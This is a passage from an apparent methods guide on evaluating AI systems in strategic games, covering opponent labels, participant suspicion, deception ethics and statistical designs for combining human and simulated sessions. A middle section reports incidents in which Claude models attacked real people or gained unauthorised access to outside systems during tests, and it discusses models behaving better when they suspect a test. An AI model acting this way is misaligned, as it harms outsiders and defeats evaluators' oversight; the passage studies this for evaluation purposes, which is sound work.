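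The guess shows how many steps of reasoning a player expects from the others. Random guesses average 50, so someone who expects them should guess 33. Someone who expects 33 should guess 22, and repeating this step indefinitely leads to zero, the equilibrium. Kim classified 21 of the 28 models as guessing lower against AIs than against humans. The median guess among those 21 was 20 against humans and 0 against AIs. Two of the other seven, Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Lite version, also guessed significantly lower against other AIs, but Kim left them out because their guesses rose again under the "like you" wording.

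OpenAI's o1 had a median guess of 21 when its opponents were labeled human, and it guessed zero every time when they were labeled AI. An evaluator would conclude from the human label alone that o1 reasons about two steps ahead, or from the AI label alone that it plays the equilibrium perfectly. Neither description is right, since a player who fully understands the game should still guess well above zero against people who don't.

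Kim interprets these results as evidence of self-awareness, defined as the "capacity to differentiate strategic reasoning based on opponent type". That definition is too broad. Barak and Costa-Gomes cite an experiment in which people guessed lower against graduate students than against undergraduates, which meets the definition but doesn't indicate self-awareness. A model could also meet it just by having different expectations about humans and AIs, which it could learn from its training text.

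The comparison between "other AI models" and "AI models like you" is more relevant to self-awareness, but the difference averaged only 1.15 points. The median guess was the same under both labels for 13 of the 21 models, though Kim acknowledges that 12 of those were already at zero and could not go lower. "Like you" may also just suggest a capable opponent, and a fourth prompt about professional game theorists could have tested this.

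A guess of 20 also doesn't imply a low opinion of people. The students in Barak and Costa-Gomes's experiment averaged 29 against each other, and two-thirds of 29 is about 19.

### A label effect that shrank with new wording

*The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) tested labels in a public goods game. Two players each receive 10 points a round and decide how many to put into a common pool. The pool grows by 60% and the players share it equally, so each contributed point returns 0.8 points to each player. Contributing nothing is the equilibrium, although both players would do better if both contributed everything.

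GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3 235B, in games of 20 rounds. The prompt described the opponent either as another AI agent or, falsely, as the model itself, so GPT-4o, for example, was told it was playing GPT-4o. The prompts also told each model to favour the group, itself, or neither.

Long and Teplica then repeated the experiment with reworded prompts. They also stopped restating the rules and the opponent's name every round, and no longer asked for the model's reasoning. The table shows how much the model's own name changed its average contribution when both players had the same instruction.

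| Model | Favour the group, first version | Favour the group, second version | Favour yourself, first version | Favour yourself, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | −2.3 | −0.5 | +3.0 | +0.1 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | −0.4 | −0.3 | +3.3 | +0.5 |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | −1.1 | +0.4 | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| **Qwen3 235B** | −2.8 | −0.1 | +2.6 | −0.6 |

Long and Teplica's figures show a much weaker effect in the second version, though they describe it as slightly weaker. Across all nine combinations of instructions, the average size of the change fell from 1.8 points to 0.4, and three of the eight effects in the table changed direction. Because they changed several things at once, the results can't show whether the wording, the reminders or the request for reasoning was responsible.

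In a third version the label was true, with four copies of one model playing together. Claude Sonnet 4 with the group instruction then contributed up to 2.5 points more when its prompt named it, but in both earlier versions it had contributed slightly less. A single pair of prompts can therefore show that labels matter but not whether they raise or lower cooperation, so an evaluator who reports that a system cooperates more with its own copies should show that the effect holds across several paraphrases of the prompt.

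### People who know they face a machine

Researchers used computer opponents long before language models, partly because they could control how the opponent played. In *Do players reason by forward induction in dynamic perfect information games?* (Ghosh, Heifetz and Verbrugge, 2016), 50 students each played 48 marble games against a program. The instructions explained, truthfully, that the program assumed the student had a plan, played its best reply to that plan and did not learn from earlier games. Participants learn much more from such a description than from "a computer", and they all start with the same information about the opponent.

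Ghosh and colleagues also describe an experiment by Hedden and Zhang in which everyone played a computer, but some participants read that their opponent was human. The two groups made similar decisions, and only about 10% of participants said afterwards that they had suspected they were playing a computer.

Other experiments have found clear differences between how people respond to machines and to other people. *Playing Against the Machine* cites a review of 138 papers, which reports that people respond less emotionally to machines and cooperate with them less. Ferraz and Houf (2026), in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, cite an experiment in which machines sustained more cooperation than people did, but only while the machines' identity was hidden.

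Knowing that an opponent is a machine can shift people's play in either direction. In the older ultimatum experiment that Lin and Kraus cite, people rejected unfair offers less often when a computer had made them. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which people rejected disadvantageous offers from an AI more often. So no standard correction can convert play against a known machine into play against a person.

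Barak and Costa-Gomes's guessing game gives fairly direct evidence about the effect of labels, because students learned nothing about their opponents' choices until the end. Half of them guessed lower against language models than against people, and the share guessing zero rose from 4% to 15%. But every student faced people first, so practice may explain part of the change. In one of the four sessions, the game against people came before any of the similar games. Without that session, the average difference falls from 6 points to 4 and could be due to chance.

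The students' winnings showed little about what they had expected the models to guess. Both models had picked 50, and in this three-player game any lower guess beats two guesses of 50, so a student could win whether they had expected zeros or 50s.

### Offers, acceptances and the machine's earnings

Fu and colleagues had 78 people bargain over 100 points, either with each other or with GPT-5.4. One player makes an offer. If the second player rejects it, the points lose value and the second player makes a counteroffer. If they reach no agreement after three offers, both get nothing.

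People's opening offers averaged 41.7 points to another person and 38.2 to GPT-5.4. They accepted 85.3% of offers below half from people and 86.0% of those from GPT-5.4. The time to agreement did not differ significantly either. Whether people seem to treat GPT-5.4 like a person therefore depends on whether an evaluator measures opening offers or acceptance.

A third group also bargained with GPT-5.4, but half the time a participant's payment came from points that an AI agent had won against someone else, so the AI's earnings could go to another participant. People had to infer this from the payment rule because the researchers did not state it outright. Acceptance of offers below half rose to 97.6%, while the average opening offer stayed at 38.3.

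A negotiating agent usually represents a company or a customer, so test participants who believe that its winnings disappear may treat it differently from people who know that somebody will receive them. If users will know whom the agent bargains for in deployment, evaluators should include that in the label.

### When talking changes the comparison

In the repeated prisoner's dilemmas of *Playing Against the Machine*, participants cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49% of rounds when they could not chat. One chat before each game raised this to 84%, and a chat before every round raised it to 85%. When participants played another person and chatted before every round, their cooperation rate was about 8 percentage points lower than with GPT-5.2. The difference was borderline statistically significant and had faded by the last three of the seven games.

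The experiment therefore shows no sign that people cooperate less with a machine than with a person when they can talk to their partner. It doesn't show whether they do without conversation, because no pair of people played in silence. GPT-5.2 also opened with cooperation in at least nine of ten games and seldom defected first, so people may have treated it in a friendlier way because of how it played rather than how it was labeled.

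The researchers also estimated which strategy best described each group's play. With a human partner and chat before every round, the most common was tit-for-tat, at 40%. With GPT-5.2 it was unconditional cooperation, also at 40%, and tit-for-tat was absent. The researchers acknowledge that someone who would have retaliated looks like an unconditional cooperator if the partner gives no reason to retaliate. This is the reverse of the problem with scripts that never defect first.

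*When Trust Collides* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of the opponent's label by deceiving participants. Thirty people played three 50-round prisoner's dilemmas, supposedly against a person, a rule-based program and a language model. All three opponents were in fact GPT-4 Turbo, and an experimenter sat in view and pretended to be the human player.

The table collects the results of these experiments. "Unseen" means the opponent was different but participants could not observe its play before choosing.

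| Measure | Opponent described as human | Opponent described as a language model | Did the actual opponent change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average guess** | 29 | 23 | Unseen |
| **Average opening offer** | 41.7 | 38.2 | Yes |
| **Offers below half accepted** | 85.3% | 86.0% | Yes |
| **Cooperation, chat before every round** | about 77% | 85% | Yes |
| **Cooperation, no chat, always GPT-4 Turbo** | 54% | 48% | No |

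The last row is the only one in which the same system played under both labels, but it is weak evidence because the study had 30 participants and the result only just reached significance. Men cooperated least with the supposed rule-based program, while women cooperated with it more than with the supposed language model. Even this design did not hold every move constant, because GPT-4 Turbo responded to what participants did. A slightly less cooperative opening by the participant could have led both sides to cooperate less for the rest of the game.

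### A two-by-two design

When an experiment changes both the opponent and the label participants read about it, the two effects can cancel out. To separate them, an evaluator tests each type of opponent under each label. The table gives invented cooperation rates for people in such an experiment.

| Actual partner | Stated to be human | Stated to be AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Human** | 60% | 50% |
| **Model** | 75% | 55% |

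The usual experiment compares a person and a model, both described truthfully. Here, that means 60% for the person and 55% for the model. The gap is only 5 points, so the evaluator might report that people treat the model almost like another person.

The other two cells give a different picture. Changing the label from human to AI lowers cooperation by 10 points when the partner is human and 20 when it is the model:

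$$\text{label effect} = \frac{(60-50)+(75-55)}{2} = 15$$

With the label held constant, people cooperate more with the model than with a person, by 15 points under the human label and 5 under the AI label:

$$\text{opponent effect} = \frac{(75-60)+(55-50)}{2} = 10$$

The model's behavior raises cooperation by 10 points and the AI label lowers it by 15, which leaves the 5-point deficit. A developer who saw only that deficit might try to make the model more cooperative, even though its behavior already attracts more cooperation than a person's does.

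The averages also don't show that the label lowers the model's rate by twice as much as a human partner's. Statisticians call this an interaction, and evaluators should report all four cells so that readers can see it. Which cell matters most depends on the claim. If users will know they are dealing with an AI, the model's expected rate is 55%. The 75% applies only if users firmly believe that the model is a person.

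The model's prompt must be the same in both cells of its row. If the evaluator also tells the model that the participant thinks it is human, the model may play differently, and the comparison will no longer measure only the effect of the participant's label.

The same design works for the label in the system's prompt. Write *J*(*Q*, AI) for a system's average result against a stand-in that its prompt calls an AI, and *J*(*H*, human) for its result against people whom the prompt calls human. The proxy gap then splits into two parts:

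$$J(Q,\text{AI})-J(H,\text{human}) = [J(Q,\text{AI})-J(Q,\text{human})] + [J(Q,\text{human})-J(H,\text{human})]$$

The first bracket is the effect of the label, which can be measured without human participants because the same stand-in plays in both conditions. If a system keeps 70% of the gain when its prompt calls the stand-in an AI and 62% when it calls it human, 8 percentage points of the gap come from the prompt. Correcting one sentence of the prompt might remove that difference, but making the stand-in better at imitating people would not.

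### Keeping every label true

Two cells of the two-by-two design require telling participants something false. Ferraz and Houf avoided this in an auction with 1,395 people by sometimes stating only the probability of each kind of opponent. Participants who read that their opponent was equally likely to be a human or an AI could face either one without having been misled.

In their auction, two players bid for a prize of 100 points. Both pay their final bid, but only the higher bidder wins. Someone who has bid 95 against a rival's 100 loses 95 points by stopping, but only 5 by bidding 105 and winning, so bids can exceed the value of the prize. Participants played 30 rounds against another person, a program trained to imitate people, or a program trained to favour the choices that had earned people more.

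The researchers estimated the effects of the description and the actual opponent together. Their baseline is a median price of 56.2 points, for people who faced a human and read only that they had "an opponent".

| Change | Effect on the median price, in points |
|---|---|
| **Instructions mention a human** | +6.7 |
| **Instructions mention an AI trained to play optimally** | −8.8 |
| **Instructions mention an AI trained to imitate humans** | +0.3 |
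| **Instructions mention only "an AI"** | −3.2 |
| **The actual opponent is a program** | −9.3 |

The third and fourth effects could easily be due to chance, so the content of the description mattered more than the fact that the opponent was a machine. An evaluator who shortens a product's real disclosure to "an AI" may measure the wrong label effect.

Exploratory analyses suggest that the labels changed how often people raised their own bid while already ahead, but not how often they answered a rival's bid. Measuring only how often people responded to rivals would have missed the effect.

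The effect of facing a program is specific to these programs. They took longer to bid than people and never gave up when only one step behind, so a person could win a round only by raising again while ahead. They also seldom joined the low-price truces that some human pairs reached. Both players finished with a profit in 14.9% of human pairs and 5.1% of pairs with a program. Both players had profited in only 28 of the 206 human pairs that the programs learned from.

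Ferraz and Houf assigned conditions by session over about six weeks, so some label effects could reflect differences between sessions. Their calculation also assumes that a label has the same effect whoever the actual opponent is. That assumption fails in the invented example, where the AI label produces a drop of 10 points for a human partner and 20 for the model.

A smaller truthful design could recover the invented effects if we instead assume that a 50% chance of facing an AI changes play half as much as certainty does.

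| What participants read | Human partner | Model partner |
|---|---|---|
| **"A human"** | 60% | Would be false |
| **"A human or an AI, with equal chance"** | 55% | 65% |
| **"An AI"** | Would be false | 55% |

The middle row gives the opponent effect of 10 points directly. Going from certainty to an even chance changes cooperation by 5 points with the human partner and 10 with the model. Doubling those figures gives full label effects of 10 and 20, assuming the effect is proportional to the probability. Ferraz and Houf instead assumed that a possible opponent has the same effect as a certain one. The evaluator should choose between these assumptions before seeing the results, or add a condition with a one-in-four chance to test them.

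### Suspicion of being tested

A label has its intended effect only if the player believes it. In the auction experiment, 61% of the participants who were told, truthfully, that their opponent was human guessed afterwards that it had been an AI. They were paid a small amount if they guessed correctly. They may have become suspicious only after the auction, but their answers make it risky to assume that players believe the instructions.

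A label's measured effect shrinks when some participants don't believe it. If believing the AI label lowers cooperation by 20 points and half the participants doubt it, the average effect is 10 points. Excluding the doubters is a poor remedy, because people who distrust instructions may also cooperate less in general. The evaluator should keep everyone in the main comparison and report the share who doubted the label.

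A language model can also suspect that the whole situation is a test. Long and Teplica's first prompts restated the rules every round, and they found signs of this suspicion in Claude Sonnet 4's written reasoning. In one game it wrote, "This is the SEVENTH reminder about the game rules". Such remarks appeared in only a few dozen of 18,000 rounds, but a model can notice something odd without writing about it.

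Suspicion is a separate belief from the opponent label. A model may accept that its partner is human and still expect that nothing it does will have consequences. Suppose a system defects in 10% of games when it expects a test and 40% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 80% of evaluation games, the evaluator will observe

$$0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 40 = 16\%$$

If the system suspects one in only 10% of games after release, the rate will be 37%. This can happen even if the opponent stays the same and the system behaves as it did before under each belief.

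Suspicion can also make a system behave worse in a test. In July 2026, during cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people who had no part in the tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

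UK AISI later replayed the situation in a simulation. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. The technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), adds that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

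The unchanged attack rate has at least two possible explanations: the model did not believe the label, or it believed the label and attacked anyway. Its answers to direct questions are evidence that it understood the situation, but they may not reflect the expectations that guided its actions. A model that doubted the label would have been right in the replay, where the targets were simulated, but wrong in the original incident.

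Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad conduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The incident supports this recommendation, since a model that mistakes a real situation for a simulation can do real harm. Strategic evaluations should therefore keep lies and betrayals in their results even when the system writes that the other player is probably fake. Evaluators can report those cases separately.

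Good conduct is harder to interpret. UK AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less often and also said more often that they were being tested. The improvement could come from better training or from this suspicion. To separate the two, an evaluator can vary the signs that the game is artificial, such as round numbers, instant replies and repeated rules, while keeping the game and the opponent's policy the same. If conduct gets worse as those signs disappear, the good conduct depended partly on suspicion.

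Asking the system during a game whether it suspects a test can make it suspect one. It is safer to let the system finish the game, then show the transcript to a separate copy and ask that copy instead. The answer indicates how suspicious the situation looks to such a model, but not whether the first copy thought about it. Searching the first copy's written reasoning for signs of suspicion also helps, though it may have suspected a test without writing that down.

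### False labels

The argument for deceiving human participants is that some questions can't be tested without it. Researchers can't truthfully tell a person that a model is certainly human, so the condition with 75% cooperation requires a lie. The harm may be slight in a short game for small sums, and the researchers can explain the deception afterwards. An ethics board approved Jiang and colleagues' experiment before they recruited participants.

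A false label, however, withholds information that people may care about when deciding whether to take part. Someone may give up money out of concern for a partner who does not exist. Deception can also damage later research, because participants who learn that researchers lie have reason to doubt true instructions. In the auction experiment, most people guessed wrongly about their human opponents even though the instructions had described them truthfully. Where participants are that sceptical, a false human label may do little more to convince them that they are playing a person.

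Disclosure law is another reason not to label a model as human. Ferraz and Houf note that the European Union's AI Act requires telling people when they are dealing with an AI, so an evaluator in the EU should get legal advice before telling participants that a model is a person. The design with stated probabilities avoids the lie and answers most of the same questions. A false label therefore needs a specific reason, such as testing a claim about what happens when users are convinced that a model is human.

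Withholding information is less serious than lying, but it still needs justification. Researchers can truthfully tell participants that they face "an opponent", whoever is playing. Fu and colleagues left participants to infer where the AI's earnings might go, because saying so explicitly could have hinted at the behaviour the study was looking for. Participants should learn the missing facts afterwards, especially if they made sacrifices for a partner whose identity they had misunderstood.

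False labels in a system's prompt raise a different risk, because they may mainly harm people outside the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet, and they gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Outsiders can be endangered when a system is wrongly told that real people are simulated, but not when it is wrongly told that a simulated person is real. An evaluator who uses a simulation label must therefore first check that the system cannot send messages, money or commands to anyone outside the test.

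## Running human sessions and combining them with simulated play

The opponent label is only one of the choices that define the human population *H*. Results also depend on who takes part, what they can win, how well they know the rules and how long they have practised.

### Who takes part

Testing a claim that a program is stronger than any human requires expert opponents, while testing a claim about a shopping agent requires people who would use one. Results can differ between populations. The Generals.io program of Straka and colleagues won 82.5% of its 1,147 games on the public ladder, but only 69.6% of its games against people rated 100 or above.

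Students are the usual laboratory sample. In *Testing the Waters*, Snowberg and Yariv (2021) gave the same paid survey to almost all the undergraduates at one university, a representative sample of Americans, and workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Correlations between behaviours were similar across the samples, but the non-students' answers were noisier. The students' average behaviour gave only bounds on the other groups' averages, so a student sample is safer for finding the direction of an effect than its level.

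Crowd workers are quicker to recruit and more varied, but some of them ask a chatbot for help. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk, with about 50 people on each. They suspected chatbot use by under 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers to 712,930 submissions. They found chatbot help in only 1% of those submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted ones.

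If chatbots make the decisions in a share *c* of sessions, the measured result is a weighted average of the human result and the result against chatbots, with weight *c* on the chatbots. At 1% this hardly matters, but at 80% the "human" sessions are mostly another proxy test. Sehgal and colleagues found chatbot help more often in longer and better-paid tasks, so strategic evaluations may attract more of it than the average study.

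The usual defences against bots and chatbot use are imperfect. *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour* (2026), an experiment on a game of trust, used a comprehension test to stop bots and disabled copying and pasting. But Xu and Malkin point out that language models answer comprehension questions at least as well as people, and a participant can still consult a chatbot on a second device. On Mechanical Turk, blocking copy and paste lowered the quality of the data. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes, and supervising participants in person is safer still.

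A comprehension test is still useful for checking that people understand the game, but it also changes *H*. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) let its 301 participants continue only once they had answered every question correctly. That suits a claim about people who know the rules, but using a similar test to evaluate a customer-service agent would exclude the confused customers who cause many real failures.

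### Stakes, instructions and practice

In experiments where one player may take money from another, people take less when the payoffs are hypothetical, according to *Taking games: a meta analysis*. Unpaid participants may therefore treat a system more considerately than opponents would in a real dispute over money. The effect of larger stakes is harder to predict. Larney, Rotella and Barclay combined 31 studies in *Stake size effects in ultimatum game and dictator game offers* because earlier results conflicted and many studies were too small to detect an effect.

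Participants should be paid according to the outcome the claim is about. If the claim concerns how much money people keep, their pay should rise with every dollar they keep. Someone who earns a bonus only for winning has a reason to gamble when behind, which would make the system's opponents look more reckless. For a persuasion game, *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) paid the equivalent of $15 an hour plus $1 for each success, so participants had a reason to try but were still paid if they lost. They learned what kind of agent they had faced only after their last game. Withholding this information is acceptable if the claim concerns people who don't know what they are facing, and the two-by-two label design shows how much the missing information matters.

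New players may lose because they don't yet understand the scoring. In *RuleSmith* (2026), three of the researchers played 120 games of a strategy game against language models. The models won only 17, mostly early games in which the researcher had not yet paid attention to the scoring rules. A study with one game per person would have made the models look stronger.

Practice also lets people find a fixed system's weaknesses. *VGC-Bench* (2025) describes a competitive Pokémon program that won games even against a player who had qualified for the world championships, but strong players could adapt and beat it after enough games. A public test lets more people look for such weaknesses. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that OpenAI Five, a program for a team video game, won 99.4% of 7,257 games over four days, counting abandoned games as wins. Its 42 losses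 came from 29 teams. A claim that the program is exploitable depends mainly on whether those teams could win again in the same way.

Suppose a system wins 70% of each person's first ten games and 50% of the next ten. The average of 60% describes neither new users nor regular ones. The evaluator should report results by game number and state what level of player experience the claim covers.

### Laboratory participants are also a proxy

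Let *D* be the people who will deal with the system after release. The difference between a simulated result and the result in deployment is then

$$J(m,Q)-J(m,D)=[J(m,Q)-J(m,H)]+[J(m,H)-J(m,D)]$$

Human sessions measure the first bracket, but the second remains unknown because real customers bargain with their own money, can take days to answer, may read about a trick someone else discovered, and may send their own AI agent.

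If the system keeps 70% of the gain against a simulated opponent and 60% against paid participants, the proxy gap is 10 points. If it later keeps only 52% against customers, the human study overestimated its performance by 8 points. Weighting each age group or dialect by its share of the customer population can remove only the part of that error due to traits the evaluator recorded. Measuring the rest requires a limited release.

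### How many sessions

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether system A lies to people more often than system B, and counts the share of sessions with at least one lie. If the true rates are 30% and 40%, the number of independent sessions needed for each system is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[0.3\times0.7+0.4\times0.6]}{(0.4-0.3)^2}\approx 353$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of declaring a difference when there is none to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the size assumed (80% power). Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of sessions needed, so telling 30% from 35% would take about 1,370 sessions per system.

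Sessions with the same person are not independent. A suspicious person who asks for proof may draw out fewer lies in every session. If each person plays *k* sessions and any two of one person's sessions have a correlation of *r*, the variance of the average grows by a factor called the design effect:

$$1+(k-1)r$$

With 60 people playing 20 sessions each and an assumed *r* of 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, so the 1,200 sessions are worth about 414 independent ones. More sessions with the same people would add less and less, and could never bring the total above 600 independent sessions, because each person contributes at most 1/*r*. If *r* were 0.3, the 1,200 sessions would be worth only 179, so the evaluator should estimate *r* in a pilot.

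Using fewer people can still be cheaper when recruiting is expensive. The table uses assumed costs of $10 to recruit and instruct each person and $2.50 per session, with *r* set to 0.1.

| Sessions per person | Design effect | People needed per system | Cost per system |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1.0 | 353 | $4,413 |
| **6** | 1.5 | 89 | $2,225 |
| **20** | 2.9 | 52 | $3,120 |

The cheapest number of sessions is the square root of (10/2.50) × (1 − *r*)/*r*, which is six here.

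Having each person play both systems can save much more. If 30 people play A and another 30 play B, for 20 sessions each, each system's 600 sessions are worth about 207 independent sessions. If all 60 people instead play ten sessions with each system, a person's general suspicion affects both averages equally and cancels in the difference, so each system's 600 sessions are worth about 667 for the comparison. This assumes that each person shifts both systems' lie rates by the same amount. The order of the sessions also has to be random, because people learn as they play.

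Ignoring these correlations makes results look too certain. With a design effect of 2.9, an ordinary 95% confidence interval would contain the true rate only about 75% of the time. Manning and Horton instead used each person once, with about three people to a game, which gives a good average over many games but little information about any single game.

### Removing luck from matches with people

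In games of chance, much of the variation in results comes from the cards or dice. A match between the poker program Libratus and four professionals took 20 days and had a $200,000 prize pool, according to *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026). Evaluators can learn more from such a match by subtracting an estimate of luck from the results. Bakhtin and colleagues did this for DORA's own random choices, and the same correction works for cards.

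Suppose that, before the last card, the evaluator estimates that the system's position will be worth 60 chips if a heart comes and −20 if it doesn't. A heart comes a quarter of the time, so the average estimate is zero. If a heart comes, the evaluator subtracts 60 from the system's final result. Otherwise, it adds 20. Poor estimates remove less of the luck but add no bias, because the corrections still average zero over many deals.

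The poker method AIVAT corrects for the cards and the program's own random choices. It also averages over the other cards the program could have held, since its opponents couldn't see them and would have acted the same way. *AIVAT* (2016) reports a threefold reduction in standard deviation, so about a tenth as many games are enough to reach the same conclusion. Kim and Sandholm describe a 10,000-hand experiment in which the program Pluribus lost chips overall to human professionals, but the AIVAT analysis showed that it was the stronger player.

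The number of hands saved depends on how many players' strategies the evaluator knows. *PokerSkill* (2026) made 5,000 hands as informative as about 150,000, but its language models faced a program with a known strategy. Matches against people save less because people don't supply the probabilities of their moves. If the evaluator also doesn't know the tested system's probabilities, it can remove only the luck of the cards. Kim and Sandholm note that doing so in two-player no-limit poker reduced the standard deviation by up to about 23%, equivalent to needing roughly 40% fewer hands.

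Evaluators must fix their estimates of each position's value before seeing the results. Kim and Sandholm deliberately fitted these estimates to the Pluribus data afterwards, and all 14 players appeared to win by enormous margins, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. They could also fit the estimates to make the same player look like a sure winner or a sure loser.

Removing luck does not remove differences between people. Four professionals are still only four people, however many hands they play.

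### A simulated average with a human correction

Simulated play can similarly make a human estimate more precise, but treating simulated sessions as if people had played them can bias the result. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a demonstration in which a model's labels matched human ones 90% of the time. An analysis that used those labels without correction was still off by about 30%, and its 95% intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

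Prediction-powered inference uses human sessions to correct the simulated average. Suppose a stand-in plays a system from *N* starting setups, each with its own scenario and role, and people play from *n* other setups drawn at random from the same source. The stand-in also plays those *n* setups. Write *Y* for a result with a person and *F* for the stand-in's result in the same setup. The estimate is

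$$\hat\theta=\bar F_N+(\bar Y_n-\bar F_n)$$

Suppose the system lies in 42% of 10,000 sessions with a simulated stand-in for a human player. In 350 further setups, it lies to people 34% of the time and to the stand-in 45% of the time. Adding the difference of −11 points to the 42% gives an estimate of 31% for how often it lies to people. This is below the 34% measured with people because the system also lied to the stand-in more often in the 350 setups than in the 10,000 sessions, which suggests that lying was more likely than usual in those setups. The estimate is unbiased no matter how inaccurate the stand-in is, because the two simulated averages have the same expected value and so cancel on average.

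The correction can add noise, however. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) gives the condition for a gain: the variance of *F* must be less than twice its covariance with *Y*. If *F* and *Y* vary equally, their correlation must be above 0.5. *PPI++* (2023) therefore adds a weight λ:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda=\bar Y_n+\lambda(\bar F_N-\bar F_n)$$

With λ at zero this is the human average alone, and with λ at 1 it is the first formula. When simulation is so plentiful that its average is practically known, the variance is

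$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\text{Var}(Y)-2\lambda\,\text{Cov}(Y,F)+\lambda^2\,\text{Var}(F)\right]$$

This is lowest when λ = Cov(*Y*, *F*)/Var(*F*). Substituting that value leaves

$$\frac{\text{Var}(Y)}{n}\,(1-\rho^2)$$

where ρ is the correlation between *Y* and *F*. A correlation of 0.5 saves 25% of the variance and one of 0.8 saves 64%, so 350 human sessions would be worth about 467 or 972. With limited simulation, the saving is ρ²/(1 + *n*/*N*). Simulating only as many extra setups as people play would halve the saving.

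Even a perfect stand-in's results have a correlation below 1 with human results, because two sessions from the same setup can end differently. Suppose a system lies in 10% of sessions in half the setups and 70% in the others. A perfect stand-in that plays each setup once has a correlation of 0.375 with the human result and saves 14%. If it plays each setup many times and the evaluator uses the average as *F*, the correlation rises to 0.61 and the saving to 37.5%. It is therefore useful to simulate each setup repeatedly as well as to simulate more setups.

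### When the correction works

People must play a random sample of the setups the stand-in covers, or the evaluator must know each setup's chance of selection. The stand-in must be finished before the human sessions begin. If someone adjusts its prompt until it matches those sessions, the correction will look smaller than it is. The tested system, its instructions and the scoring must stay the same.

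Estimating λ also requires enough human sessions. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that for normally distributed results, the weighted method beats human data alone only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2). This threshold is 0.24 with 20 sessions and 0.1 with 102. The paper also finds that using the same sessions to choose λ and calculate the interval can make the interval too narrow. One remedy is to split the sessions in half, choose λ on one half, apply it to the other, then swap.

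*Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (Broska and Howes, 2026) adapts the method to clustered data, such as several sessions with one person. In the paper's test on television news, the standard method's 95% intervals contained the true value less than 60% of the time. The paper's formulas show that how much the method reduces the number of human sessions needed depends on how well the predictions track differences between clusters as well as between single sessions.

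For the 60 people with 20 sessions each, most of the benefit can disappear if the stand-in responds to the setup but not to the person, and every session uses a new random setup. A session-level correlation of 0.5 then saves only 0.25/2.9, or about 9%, because the stand-in can't predict who is suspicious. The 1,200 sessions would be worth about 453 independent ones, up from 414 but well below the 552 that the 25% saving would suggest.

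Gains in practice have been modest. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) proposed treating human responses as the gold standard and predictions as cheaper, less informative observations. Hullman and colleagues report that when the paper applied this to moral dilemmas, adding 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 human ones gave an effective sample of at most 11,275 human decisions. In the formula above, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35.

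The method can also compare two versions of a system. In *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package*, van Loon and Kanopka (2026) describe software that uses a pilot to divide a budget between people and predictions. In their example, each person costs $5 and each prediction costs one cent. With $5,000, the software recommends 970 people and 7,500 simulated participants, which gives a standard error of 0.043, compared with 0.060 for 1,000 people alone. The example uses invented data in which the predictions closely track the outcomes, so a real evaluation would probably gain less. In *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) propose combining large experiments between AI agents with smaller ones with people to study negotiation, but they have not yet tested this.

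### A staged plan

The first stage is a broad screening with several kinds of proxy, such as scripts, other models and a stand-in that the evaluator has checked against people. The results should suggest what to test with people, but should not be treated as conclusive. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 156 experiments in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant with people.

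The evaluator next runs a pilot with a few dozen people to learn whether they understand the rules, how quickly they improve, how similar one person's sessions are to each other, and how well the stand-in predicts their results. The evaluator can then calculate the sample size and decide whether simulation is worth adding. Before the main sessions, the evaluator should write down the outcome to be measured, the criteria for excluding data, how suspected chatbot use will be handled, and the method of analysis.

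Most of the human sessions should go where proxies disagree or where a wrong answer would do the most harm. If a script ranks A above B and the stand-in ranks B above A, people should play both. Some sessions should still go to randomly chosen setups where the proxies agree, because proxies built on the same model can make the same mistake.

Because the sampling is uneven, the sessions need to be weighted. Suppose the proxies agree on 8,000 setups and disagree on 2,000, and people play 2% of the first group and 20% of the second. That gives 160 sessions from the first group and 400 from the second. In a plain average, the disputed setups would count for 71% of the result, although they are only 20% of all setups. Each session from the first group should therefore count for 50 setups and each from the second for 5, both in the human average and in the correction.

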